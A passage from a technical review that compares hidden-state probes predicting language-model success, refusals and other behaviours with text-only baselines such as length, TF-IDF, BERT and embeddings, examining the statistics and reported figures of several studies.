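On code, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scores 0.27 higher than the length baseline but only 0.05 higher than the stronger TF-IDF baseline. The model solved 14% of the problems. If that rate holds in the test set, it solved about 48 of the 341 problems there, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly 0.05. Only a paired comparison could show whether a lead of 0.05 is real, and the published results table has no confidence intervals.

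This weakens the conclusion of Di Cicco's 444-task study, which used the same benchmark. Length scored about the same in both studies (0.66 in Di Cicco's, 0.59 to 0.64 in this one), but TF-IDF word counts reached 0.83 to 0.86 in this one. If TF-IDF did as well on Di Cicco's tasks, it would match the residualized probe's 0.842. It might not, because the models and the definitions of success differ. Still, controlling for length does not rule out that the probe mainly detects the type of programming problem.

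On GSM8K, a simple word count is a better text baseline than TF-IDF for both models. One likely reason is that standard TF-IDF software rescales every prompt's vector to the same magnitude, which removes most of the information about prompt length. A classifier given both the word count and the TF-IDF features would be a fairer baseline for the probe than either one alone, and it would take very little compute to run.

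The averages that Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasize make the probe's lead on mathematics look larger. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, they report 0.84 for the probe and 0.64 for TF-IDF, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and the model solved two of them, which gives 56 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe ranked 51 of these pairs correctly (0.911) and TF-IDF ranked 33 correctly (0.589). These 30 problems have the same weight in the average as 5,000 problems from MATH. Without AIME, the probe's lead drops from 0.20 to 0.13.

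The same small test, AIME 2025, makes one of the two cases where the probe scored below the length baseline hard to interpret. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose model, length averaged 0.73 and the probe 0.68 on mathematics answers produced with greedy decoding. The model solved none of the AIME problems, and AUROC is undefined without any correct answers, so it is unclear what the average includes. A nonlinear probe on the same model scored 0.75. When the researchers instead graded the majority answer among five samples, the linear probe led length by 0.85 to 0.69, but that average includes an AIME score of 0.93 based on a single solved problem.

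The probe's other loss to TF-IDF was on code, where it scored 0.81 and TF-IDF scored 0.83 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A difference of 0.02 on 341 problems could easily be chance, but it fits a pattern. This model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and its failures seem harder to predict from the prompt-final state than those of related models. On MATH, its probe scored 0.74, while probes on the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics models from the Qwen2.5-7B family scored 0.77, 0.84 and 0.85.

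### When the model reasons for longer

A reasoning model's success depends partly on what it writes after the prompt, which the hidden state at the end of the prompt cannot contain. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three settings for reasoning effort. The probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one, while TF-IDF's fell from 0.68 to 0.58. Because the model's failures also became harder to predict from the text, the probe's decline can't be due only to how the network stores information.

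AIME accounts for about four fifths of the probe's fall. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 problems, leaving two wrong answers and again 56 pairs, of which the probe ranked 21 correctly. On the larger datasets the picture is mixed:

| Dataset | Probe, low effort | Probe, high effort | TF-IDF, low effort | TF-IDF, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
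| AMC | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The AMC test set has 2,975 problems from American school competitions. AMC, which the averages leave out, provides better evidence of a decline than AIME does. The model's accuracy on AMC rose from 60% to 84%, while the probe's score fell by 0.10 and its lead over TF-IDF shrank from 0.10 to 0.07. The probe's score didn't fall on MATH.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, averaged 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. They suggest that the hidden state still contains the information about success, but no longer in a linear form. The gap again comes from AIME, where the nonlinear probe scored 0.858 and the linear one 0.375, based on the same two wrong answers. On MATH and GSM8K, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one at high effort. These results therefore give little reason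 to think that a more flexible probe would help with reasoning models.

### A lead that owes nothing to the model

Each AMC problem comes with a difficulty score estimated from the results of students who took the competitions. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes and TF-IDF classifiers to predict this score and, separately, the fraction of the model's sampled answers that were correct. They evaluated both sets of predictions with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

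| Target | Probe | TF-IDF | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| The model's own success rate | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

(The ranges cover two Qwen mathematics models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B.)

The probe beat TF-IDF by about 0.1 at predicting how hard students found a problem, even though that difficulty doesn't depend on what Qwen or GPT-OSS knows. It did better because hidden states summarize a mathematics problem better than word counts do, especially with only 640 training problems. A similar advantage could explain much of the probe's lead at predicting the model's success. That lead is somewhat larger, but the two targets differ in how noisy they are, so the extra lead can't be credited to model-specific information.

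Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the hidden states encode a notion of difficulty specific to the model, because the probe predicts GPT-OSS's failures on AMC better than the students' scores do at every reasoning setting. This shows that the model and the students find different problems hard. But the probe was trained on the model's grades, unlike the students' scores, and a text classifier trained on those grades could also learn, say, that the model is better at algebra than students are and worse at geometry. The comparison with students' scores therefore doesn't settle whether the hidden states encode model-specific difficulty. A better comparison would be with a probe trained on the same grades but using another model's hidden states.

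### Text embeddings

*PreMaQ* compares its probe with a text embedding, though for a different kind of label. Its main targets are two measures of how easy a program will be to maintain. One is a score based on warnings from Pylint, which checks Python code for bad style and likely mistakes. The other is an index computed from the program's size and the complexity of its logic. Four models with 6.7 to 27 billion parameters wrote programs for 2,695 Python tasks. The probe is a small neural network that takes activations from every layer at the last prompt token.

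The probe's predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the style score and 0.65 with the index. The correlation was only 0.32 for the fraction of tests that a program passed, which is the measure closest to correctness. For that measure, the study compared the probe with a constant forecast, so it doesn't show whether the probe predicts correctness better than the text does.

The text embedding and the probe were also compared on choosing which of four models had written the most maintainable code, using 1,534 tasks where at least two of the models had written a correct program. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice 100%, always using the model with the best average scored 17.2%, the embedding 49.6% and the probe 59.5%. The embedding and the probe used the same type of classifier and the same data splits, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Averaging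 their predictions scored 60.7%. The study calls the two signals complementary, but this average was only about one point better than the probe alone, compared with 11 points better than the embedding alone.

The embedding came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that summarizes a text in 384 numbers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an embedding with 3,072 numbers for trivia. A better embedding might close some of the 10-point gap. *PreMaQ* has no length or TF-IDF baseline. Length would be an especially natural baseline because the maintainability index falls as a program gets longer, and a long task description may well call for a long program.

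The probe also appears to have learned features of particular benchmarks. With training on three of the four task collections and testing on the fourth, the style score's average correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.22, and it was negative for Qwen3.5-27B on LiveCodeBench. The index generalized better, at 0.52.

### BERT and its successors

A pretrained classifier that reads the whole text should do better than word counts, which ignore word order, or a small embedding model, which compresses the text severely. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a classifier based on BERT. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B worked through mathematics problems by chain of thought, writing out their reasoning before the answer. The problems came from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), a collection of olympiad problems and a set of Chinese school exercises called cn-k12.

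For each model and dataset, they collected 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, half of them answered correctly. GPT-4o mini graded the training answers. Human annotators graded the test answers for Llama and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of them, while Mistral's test grades came from GPT-4o mini alone. The probe was a neural network with three hidden layers, trained separately on each layer of the model. These are the accuracies before the model had written anything:

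| Dataset | Llama: BERT | Llama: probe | Mistral: BERT | Mistral: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe is ahead in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, a difference of less than about 4 points could be chance if the two classifiers' errors were independent. Three of the six leads are that small, although a paired test would be more sensitive. Afzal and colleagues also compare layers by their accuracy on the test problems and don't describe choosing one on validation data. Picking the best of 33 layers this way could easily add a point or two to the probe's score, which might account for its 1.6-point lead on school exercises with Mistral but not for its larger lead on olympiad problems with Llama.

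Afzal and colleagues call BERT a strong baseline and attribute the probe's lead to information about the model's intermediate calculations that BERT has no access to. But their description suggests that they used BERT to produce a fixed vector of 768 numbers, which they fed to the same kind of network as the hidden states. That makes the baseline closer to a text embedding than to a fine-tuned classifier. Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, and it has about 110 million parameters to Llama's 8 billion. Llama may simply represent the content of an olympiad problem better, which would help predict how any model does on it.

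Both classifiers may also have been predicting solution length, which is simpler than predicting mathematical success. The researchers cut off every answer at 512 tokens, and Llama's answers to the olympiad problems averaged 402, so a fair number probably hit the limit before reaching a result. A classifier can do well on such problems by estimating length. Di Cicco similarly limited each program to 1,024 tokens.

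Evidence from a stronger text classifier is scarce and comes from after the model has begun writing its reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies Ouro, a model that passes its input through the same layers several times. The probe uses hidden states from 48 tokens into the written reasoning, and the text classifiers get the words up to that point. On 412 answers that had not revealed a result by then, according to the study's filter, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. A TF-IDF classifier scored 0.641 (95% interval for the difference: 0.032 to 0.206), and a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a larger successor to BERT, scored 0.770.

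The probe clearly beat word counts, but 45 wrong answers among the 412 were too few to show whether it or DeBERTa, a modern text classifier, was better. Comparing the two at the end of the prompt instead would give both less information. DeBERTa would lose 48 tokens of reasoning, and the probe would lose whatever the model had computed while writing them. That computation seems to help prediction, since the later hidden states added 0.049 to the 0.709 scored by a baseline that already included the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

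## Probes against text classifiers on refusal and other behaviors

A model often refuses a question for reasons visible in the question's wording, such as a date later than the model's training data. A text classifier should predict these refusals about as well as a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides data to test this. Three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B) answered 784 factual questions, 488 of them about recent events that their training data mostly doesn't cover. Qwen3-1.7B then graded every answer, including the other models', as correct, wrong or a refusal.

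Llama refused 475 of the 488 recent questions and, judging by the published percentages, about 25 of the 296 older ones. Predicting a refusal for every recent question and an answer for every older one would be right about 95% of the time. Recent questions are easy to recognize from the text because nearly all of them name a year. A classifier using only simple text features, such as length and any year mentioned, identified the recent questions with 95.2% accuracy.

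Qwen also refused only recent questions, but it refused just 147 of the 488 and answered the other 341, usually incorrectly. To predict Qwen's refusals, a classifier has to separate the recent questions Qwen refused from those it answered, which is harder to do from the text.

### The beat-both-baselines rule

Kazei counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model if and only if it is more accurate than two baselines. One always predicts the more common outcome, and the other is the best of four text classifiers. The four are TF-IDF, a logistic regression on simple features of the text, the same regression with the question's subject area added, and a version that also has a label marking the question as well known, obscure or recent. The probe's margin is its accuracy at its best layer minus that of the best text classifier.

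The first baseline is necessary because a text classifier can do worse than a constant guess. Llama answered 80.7% of the older questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would be 80.7% accurate. The best text classifier was 79.4% accurate. The probe was 85.2% accurate, which is 5.8 points better than the text classifier but only 4.4 points better than the constant guess.

| Model and prediction | Constant guess | Best text classifier | Probe | Margin over text (points) |
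|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: is the question recent? | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 3.0 |
| Qwen: correct answer | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 |
| Qwen: refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
| Qwen: refusal or wrong answer, recent questions only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | 9.6 |
| Gemma: refusal or wrong answer | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 |
| Llama: refusal or wrong answer | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 |

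The rows on refusal exclude questions that the model answered correctly. Llama's refusals are so predictable from the text that the probe could have beaten the text classifier by at most 6.4 points, and its lead of 2.2 points on about 540 questions could be chance. On Qwen and Gemma, the text classifiers left more room for improvement, and the probes' leads are too large to be chance. For Qwen, the probe's lead in predicting refusals is about three times its lead in predicting correct answers.

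### Where the rule goes wrong

The first row of the table is a counterexample to the rule. Whether a question concerns recent events depends only on the question, so the label is the same for all three models. Yet the probe predicts it 3.0 points better than the best text classifier, a difference too large to be chance on 784 questions. Under the rule, this would be evidence of information inside the model. Kazei sensibly treats it only as a check that the recent questions are recognizable, but the rule doesn't include that exception. The hidden state is probably just a better summary of the question, as with the difficulty of mathematics problems for students. This could also explain all of Qwen's 2.4-point lead on correct answers.

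A probe can also fail the test even when the hidden state contains information that the text classifier lacks. On Qwen's 153 obscure older questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the best text classifier at predicting correct answers, but conditional probing might still have shown that the hidden state adds information to the text features. The rule is therefore a useful minimum standard for claiming that a probe beats the text, but it can't establish what the hidden state contains.

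Kazei reports the probe's accuracy at the best of 29 layers, including the final normalized state, chosen without separate data, which gives the probe a small advantage. When Kazei repeated the layer search with shuffled labels, the margin averaged 0.6 points and exceeded 1.3 points in 5% of runs. This effect is too small to explain the probe's leads on refusals, but it makes leads of around one point meaningless.

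The labels matter more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had access to web search, regraded all of Qwen's answers and changed 38 of Qwen's own grades from refusal to wrong answer. The two can be hard to tell apart. Qwen claimed that the United States had no Treasury secretary as of January 2025, and then graded that answer as a refusal. With Gemini's grades, the probe's lead over TF-IDF on refusals fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

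### The first word of a refusal

There is better evidence that the refusal probe on Qwen uses information about the model. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei passed the probe's learned direction through the matrix that turns Qwen's final state into next-token scores. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", including two in Chinese. The probe was most accurate at the final layer, where the state directly determines the first word of the answer.

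Kazei then tested the direction's effect by changing the hidden state. On 30 recent questions that Qwen had answered incorrectly, adding a vector in this direction, about as long as the state itself, raised the share of answers with a refusal-style opening from 10% to 97%. But only 30% of the answers became refusals. In the rest, Qwen wrote something like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing the first token to be "As", without changing the hidden state, produced refusals on 37% of the same questions, but 30 questions are too few to distinguish that rate from 30%.

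So this probe predicts refusals largely by detecting that Qwen is about to write the word that usually begins them. This is information about the model, since another model may begin its refusals differently or not refuse at all. But it is available mainly at the end of the network, just before the answer begins, and it doesn't show that Qwen represents what it does and doesn't know.

### Refusals without a date to go by

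Text classifiers do much worse when the questions have no obvious cue like a recent date. Llama also refused 62.9% of a sample from PopQA, a set of questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure, and 31.5% of a sample from TriviaQA. Kazei drew subsets with equal numbers of refusals and answers, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Best text classifier | Probe | Margin (points) |
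|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 66.0% | 84.5% | 18.4 |
| TriviaQA | 64.8% | 90.2% | 25.4 |

On the original questions, the same model's refusal probe had beaten text classification by only 2.2 points. Its lead grew in the new samples, though the probe was no more accurate, because the text classifiers became much less accurate once Llama's refusals no longer followed the date. A probe's lead on refusals therefore depends heavily on the questions, and a useful probe can look redundant on a benchmark where obvious cues in the text predict refusals.

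These text baselines are weak, however. Each was trained on about 400 to 475 questions, and names rarely recur in trivia questions, so a classifier based on word counts had little chance of learning which subjects Llama would decline to discuss. A large text-embedding model may have learned from its own training which films are famous. Some of the 18 to 25 points could come from that kind of information, which isn't specific to Llama. Kazei acknowledges that the baselines are probably a lower bound on what a text classifier could do.

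Refusals can also inflate a probe's score on correctness if researchers grade them as incorrect answers. Llama's correctness probe beat the text classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. After Kazei removed the refusals, the leads were 20.8 and 17.7. The grading method differed between the two analyses, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that predicting refusals accounts for only a small part of the probe's lead.

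### Malicious prompts and broken formats

Ashok and May used probes to predict several behaviors from the hidden state at the last input token. On a validation set, they found the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of a probe's predictions were right. Below this threshold, the probe makes no prediction and the model answers as usual.

The share of prompts on which the probe made a prediction varied greatly with the behavior. It made predictions about refusal for more than 83% of prompts in WildJailbreak, which mixes malicious and harmless requests, and for 44% and 15% of prompts in two datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Over 90% of its predictions were right on each of these three datasets. When predicting whether the model would write valid JSON (a structured data format), the probe made predictions for a little over 8% of prompts on two datasets and none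 on the third.

One would expect this pattern if the probe were mainly using the text. Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse malicious requests, so a classifier that recognized a malicious request would usually predict a refusal correctly. The wording of unanswerable questions may provide weaker cues, and an ordinary question gives little hint that the model will break a JSON format. Testing this explanation would require running a text classifier on the same prompts with the same 90% threshold, then comparing how many predictions each method can make at that accuracy.

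High accuracy on the selected prompts also means little unless it is compared with always guessing the most common outcome, which meets the 90% threshold whenever that outcome occurs at least 90% of the time. For one measure of low confidence, Ashok and May made the task easier by keeping only the quarter of answers in which the model was most confident and the quarter in which it was least confident. Even so, probes for low confidence typically made predictions on only about 4% of test prompts.

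In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that probes that detect malicious prompts learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness, since classifiers that use only n-grams (short word sequences) perform about as well. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) offers counterevidence from unsafe items that a classifier had missed. A text-only control caught 6.6% to 55.8% of them, while a predictor based on the internal state caught 29.1% to 80.6%.

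The two results are compatible because they concern different predictions. Wang and colleagues discuss probes that predict whether a prompt is malicious. A person could judge that from the prompt without running any model, so it isn't surprising that the text is enough. *Regime-Conditional Verification* concerns a classifier's errors, which depend on the classifier as well as the input. If that classifier relies on wording, the unsafe items it misses will tend to look harmless, and another text classifier is likely to miss many of them too. The reply therefore shows that internal states can help find errors that text classifiers miss, but not that probes for malicious prompts have learned more than surface patterns.

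Neither result directly shows whether a model will refuse. A model may comply with a malicious request or refuse a harmless one, and a refusal probe would need to beat a classifier that detects malicious prompts in these cases.

### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a decision that the model makes after reasoning. Qwen3-8B follows a synthetic group conversation and writes out its reasoning about whether to speak, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. It then gives its decision as a single token.

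In Mendi and Bent's dataset, the moments that called for the assistant to speak came from scenarios written for that purpose, while many of the others came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could predict the decision by recognizing the kind of conversation, so the researchers compared examples within the same type of scenario, such as those built around a factual error. They chose which layer to probe using only the training data.

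On three-line excerpts, before any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 (reported spread 0.034) and TF-IDF's was 0.631 (reported spread 0.053). Both spreads are at least as large as the difference between the two scores, so there is little evidence that the probe was better. On complete conversations, the probe modestly outperformed the text classifier before reasoning.

When Mendi and Bent turned off the reasoning, the same model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Much of the decision therefore seems to depend on what the model writes after the prompt, so it makes sense that the hidden state at the end of the prompt would contain little about it.

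The probe reached 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but comparing this with TF-IDF's 0.631 is no longer fair, because the hidden state also reflected the reasoning while the text classifier still had only the conversation. If the reasoning ends by concluding that the assistant should speak, word counts from those last sentences might predict the decision almost as well. Consistent with this, the probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose only near the end. A fair test would give both classifiers the same text, as in the study of Ouro's written reasoning, where the probe's lead over word counts was much smaller.

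Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision immediately. A probe on its hidden state at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, while TF-IDF reached 0.621. The next token is the decision, so the state already contains almost everything needed to produce it. But the model's only input is also the conversation, so the 0.376 gap reflects how poorly word counts imitate the model rather than information missing from the text.

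### The next event in a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of storytelling, makes the most careful comparison with text embeddings. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the same prompt, "Write a long story". Each model's hidden state at the end of the prompt was therefore the same for every story and couldn't predict how the stories would differ. The probes instead used hidden states from the end of each main event in a story.

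The task was to predict whether the next events in a story would change a character's mental state, the relations between characters, or the world around them. One event could involve several of these changes. GPT-6 Sol labeled the events, and in a check on 30 stories, at least two of three human annotators accepted 91.9% of the events it had identified.

The text classifiers received the story up to the same point. Their main inputs were two embeddings from a Google model, each with 3,072 numbers. One embedding summarized the whole story so far, and the other averaged separate embeddings of the passages between event endings. Jung and colleagues used the same type of classifier and tuning procedure for text and hidden states. They also tried TF-IDF, text length and an embedding of only the last three sentences.

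They measured average precision, which is higher when a predictor ranks events of the target type near the top. Unlike AUROC's, its baseline depends on how common that type is. A constant prediction scored between 0.43 and 0.47, averaged over the three types of change. The results for the next event were as follows:

| Model | Whole story | Averaged passages | Last three sentences | TF-IDF | Probe | Probe's lead over best text score |
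|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.608 | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.528 | 0.656 | 0.066 |

TF-IDF, which is based on word counts alone, was weaker than every embedding in the table. The probe's lead over TF-IDF was 0.10 to 0.16, about twice its lead over the best embedding. For three of the models, the best text input was the last three sentences, which Jung and colleagues did not include in their main significance tests.

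Those tests compare the probe with the other two embeddings, using paired intervals based on 10,000 resamples of the 100 test stories. The researchers made 120 such comparisons across models and distances into the future, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/120, the next below 0.05/119, and so on. All eight comparisons for the next event passed, each with a corrected p-value of 0.012, the lowest possible with 10,000 resamples and 120 comparisons.

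The probe's lead shrank for later events. For the second event ahead, it was only 0.008 to 0.027 over the better of the two main embeddings and wasn't statistically significant for any model. For the fourth, the better embedding outscored the probe for three of the four models, though the probe still clearly beat a constant prediction. The evidence therefore supports an advantage over text only for the next event, which began an average of 344 characters after the previous event ended. Without the text comparison, hidden states would have seemed to give the probe an advantage for at least four events ahead.

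## Tests that remove or shift the cues in the questions

A cue that works in training usually works in the test too, because most studies draw both sets of questions from the same source. If researchers change the questions so that the cue stops working, a predictor that relied on it will do worse. Seo and colleagues removed some question formats and tested on unfamiliar subjects, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia and tested on other datasets. In both studies the probe usually beat the text classifier after the change, even where the text classifier had previously done better. It's less clear that the probe won because it had information about the model.

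### Scoring the question alone

Seo and colleagues put factual questions to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, grade the answers, and train a small neural network to predict the grades from the hidden state at the point where the answer begins. They then train a second network of the same design on the same grades, but its input is an embedding of the question from sBERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters. They call the second network's score the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, and subtract it from the probe's score:

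self-awareness ≈ score from LLaMA's hidden state − score from sBERT's embedding.

On an AUROC scale from 0 to 100, where guessing scores 50, the question alone scored 66.67 on Mintaka, 68.13 on SimpleQuestions, 68.37 on HaluEval, 69.40 on Explain, 70.14 on HotpotQA and 82.61 on ParaRel. The question is thus a fairly good predictor on the first five datasets and a very good one on ParaRel. Seo and colleagues point out that earlier papers reported scores above 80 on datasets like these as evidence that models recognize their own errors.

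On Explain, the question-only classifier was 65.65% accurate, below the 68.36% it would have scored by always predicting that LLaMA would answer incorrectly. Seo and colleagues note that the classifier's accuracy always exceeds the share of questions that LLaMA answers correctly, but this is the wrong comparison when most of LLaMA's answers are wrong.

The subtraction rests on three assumptions. The first, already discussed, is that the contributions of the question and the model add up. The other two are that sBERT captures the same question information as LLaMA, and that it has too little factual knowledge to help predict what LLaMA knows. These two are hard to satisfy together. Darwin's birth year is an easier question than an obscure wrestler's for almost any model, so fame counts as question information. But recognizing famous people takes factual knowledge, and a model too small to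 store their birth years may also be too small to tell who is well known. If LLaMA's hidden state encodes fame and sBERT's embedding doesn't, the effect of fame is wrongly included in the estimate of self-awareness. AQE is therefore better read as a minimum for how much can be predicted from the question.

### Three shortcuts

Seo and colleagues attribute the question-only scores mainly to incomplete answer keys, domain and question format.

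A ParaRel question asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the answer key accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If LLaMA answers "mathematics", the answer counts as wrong. A classifier can learn from such cases to predict failure whenever a question asks for someone's field of work. This would improve its score without it learning anything about LLaMA's knowledge, and the gain would disappear if someone added the missing answers to the key. Mintaka's questions include extra details that leave only one correct answer, such as which director of *Goodfellas* attended New York University's film school.

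The domain shortcut works even when the key is complete, but it fails on exceptions. If LLaMA does poorly on history questions but usually answers those about Abraham Lincoln correctly, a classifier that uses only the domain will still predict failure on a question about him.

Format made a large difference in Mintaka, where LLaMA answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.

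The list also leaves out questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?", which tend to produce wrong answers because the right one changes over time. Difficulty varies within competition mathematics, and Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict much of that variation for students from word counts. Seo and colleagues expect difficulty to matter little within a dataset because they assume its questions are usually about equally hard, which isn't true of competition mathematics.

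### When the input already contains the answer

A cruder problem in some benchmarks is that the wording of an answer can give away whether it is right. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets, and in four of them the input already contains an answer that the detector has to judge. To check for giveaways in the wording, the paper compares the text of the wrong answer with that of the reference answer. It calls this check a text-embedding baseline, but the check uses TF-IDF similarity. The check reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

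This check needs the reference answer, so it can't be used as a predictor in practice. It may also overstate the problem, since a correct answer copied from the key will resemble the key. A second experiment provides better evidence. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

Their probes use hidden states from the answer's tokens, so the drop isn't direct evidence about probes that read the end of a prompt. It also doesn't affect the HaluEval score of 68.37 above, because Seo and colleagues gave LLaMA the questions without prepared answers and graded what it wrote.

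### ParaRel with unseen domains

ParaRel's questions fall into 31 domains, each covering one kind of fact. In the original test, the training and test questions came from the same 15 domains. The probe scored 88.76 and the question-only classifier 82.61, a lead of 6.15 points. Seo and colleagues then tested both on the other 16 domains. Both scores fell, to 70.34 for the probe and 57.55 for the question-only classifier, but the probe's lead grew to 12.79 points.

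The question-only classifier lost more because it had depended more on the domain, which is a strong cue on ParaRel. A classifier that has learned that LLaMA fails on questions about fields of work can't use that on an unfamiliar kind of question. The probe lost this cue too, but it had others, which count for more when the domain sorts fewer of the pairs, as in the earlier two-domain example.

Seo and colleagues interpret the larger lead as a sign that reducing question cues makes the use of model information "more activated". But for ParaRel, both tests appear to use the same training questions. If so, the probe is also essentially the same, and only the test questions differ.

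Some other ways of measuring the lead show no growth. In the original test, the question-only classifier was 17.39 points short of a perfect score, and the probe closed 35% of that gap. With unseen domains, the probe closed 30% of a 42.45-point gap. The probe's lead in accuracy did rise, from 7.26 points in the original test to 11.73 with unseen domains. But LLaMA answered 60.45% of the new questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 60.45% of the time, more often than the question-only classifier's 55.09%. The probe's 66.82% beats that constant guess by only 6.37 points.

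The unseen-domain test also leaves some of the domain effect in place. Success rates probably still differ among the 16 new domains, and a classifier may be able to guess which ones are hard. If LLaMA's hidden states allow a better guess than sBERT's embeddings do, part of the probe's lead comes from that guess. Scores within each domain would show how much this matters. With 13,974 test questions, the lead isn't due to chance in the selection of questions, but it depends on a single division of the domains, and a different choice of 16 could give a noticeably different result.

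### The other datasets

Seo and colleagues made similar changes to two other datasets, Mintaka and HotpotQA. They removed yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka, then trained on questions about books, films, music and sports and tested on questions about history, geography, politics and video games. They removed yes-or-no questions and questions that compare two options from HotpotQA. They also built a dataset called Explain, whose questions call for an explanation of a person, place, work or event, such as the Battle of Gettysburg. A grader marks an answer wrong if it contains any factual error.

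Several of their published differences don't match the scores they come from. The leads below are recomputed from the AUROCs.

| Dataset | Questions | Question only, 8B | Probe, 8B | Lead, 8B | Lead, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 | 3.90 |
| ParaRel | Unseen domains | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 | 15.37 |
| Mintaka | Original | 66.67 | 77.09 | 10.42 | 10.68 |
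| Mintaka | Two formats removed | 64.06 | 75.70 | 11.64 | 11.19 |
| Mintaka | Two formats removed, unseen domains | 61.62 | 72.79 | 11.17 | 12.26 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 70.14 or 68.37 | 80.58 | 10.44 or 12.21 | 10.63 |
| HotpotQA | Comparisons removed | 55.37 | 73.17 | 17.80 | 14.86 |
| Explain | Original | 69.40 | 84.68 | 15.28 | 16.00 |
| Explain | Unseen domains | 61.89 | 68.55 | 6.66 | 8.87 |

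The correction matters most for Mintaka. The paper gives the 8B model's original lead as 8.54, apparently because it subtracts HaluEval's accuracy of 68.55 instead of Mintaka's AUROC of 66.67. The printed figure makes the lead seem to grow by about three points when the cues are removed, but the corrected lead hardly changes. For the 70B model, the original ParaRel lead should be 3.90 instead of 2.90, and the Mintaka lead with two formats removed should be 11.19 instead of 10.19.

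HotpotQA's original question-only score is 70.14 in one table and 68.37 in another, and the second is identical to HaluEval's score. The results without comparison questions are also odd, because the probe leads the question-only classifier by 17.80 points in AUROC but only 0.28 in accuracy. The question-only classifier is reportedly 76.03% accurate, about five points better than always predicting that the model will answer wrongly. A classifier that gained those five points and ranked everything else at random would have an AUROC of at least 59, yet the reported value is 55.37. HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that the probe's lead grows when comparison questions are removed.

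On Explain, the lead shrank by more than half for the 8B model and almost as much for the 70B model. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden-state method generalizes poorly to long answers, but the smaller lead also contradicts their broader finding that leads grow when question cues are removed. Explain's prompts differ only in the name they contain. The probe may have learned from LLaMA's hidden states which musicians or films tend to produce errors, and little of that would carry over to politicians or historical events.

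The probe stays ahead in all nine comparisons for both model sizes, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the cues that were removed. But the lead clearly grew only on ParaRel and, if its figures are right, HotpotQA. (The model's first-token confidence, which Seo and colleagues also tested, was less sensitive to these changes.)

### From trivia to cities and medals

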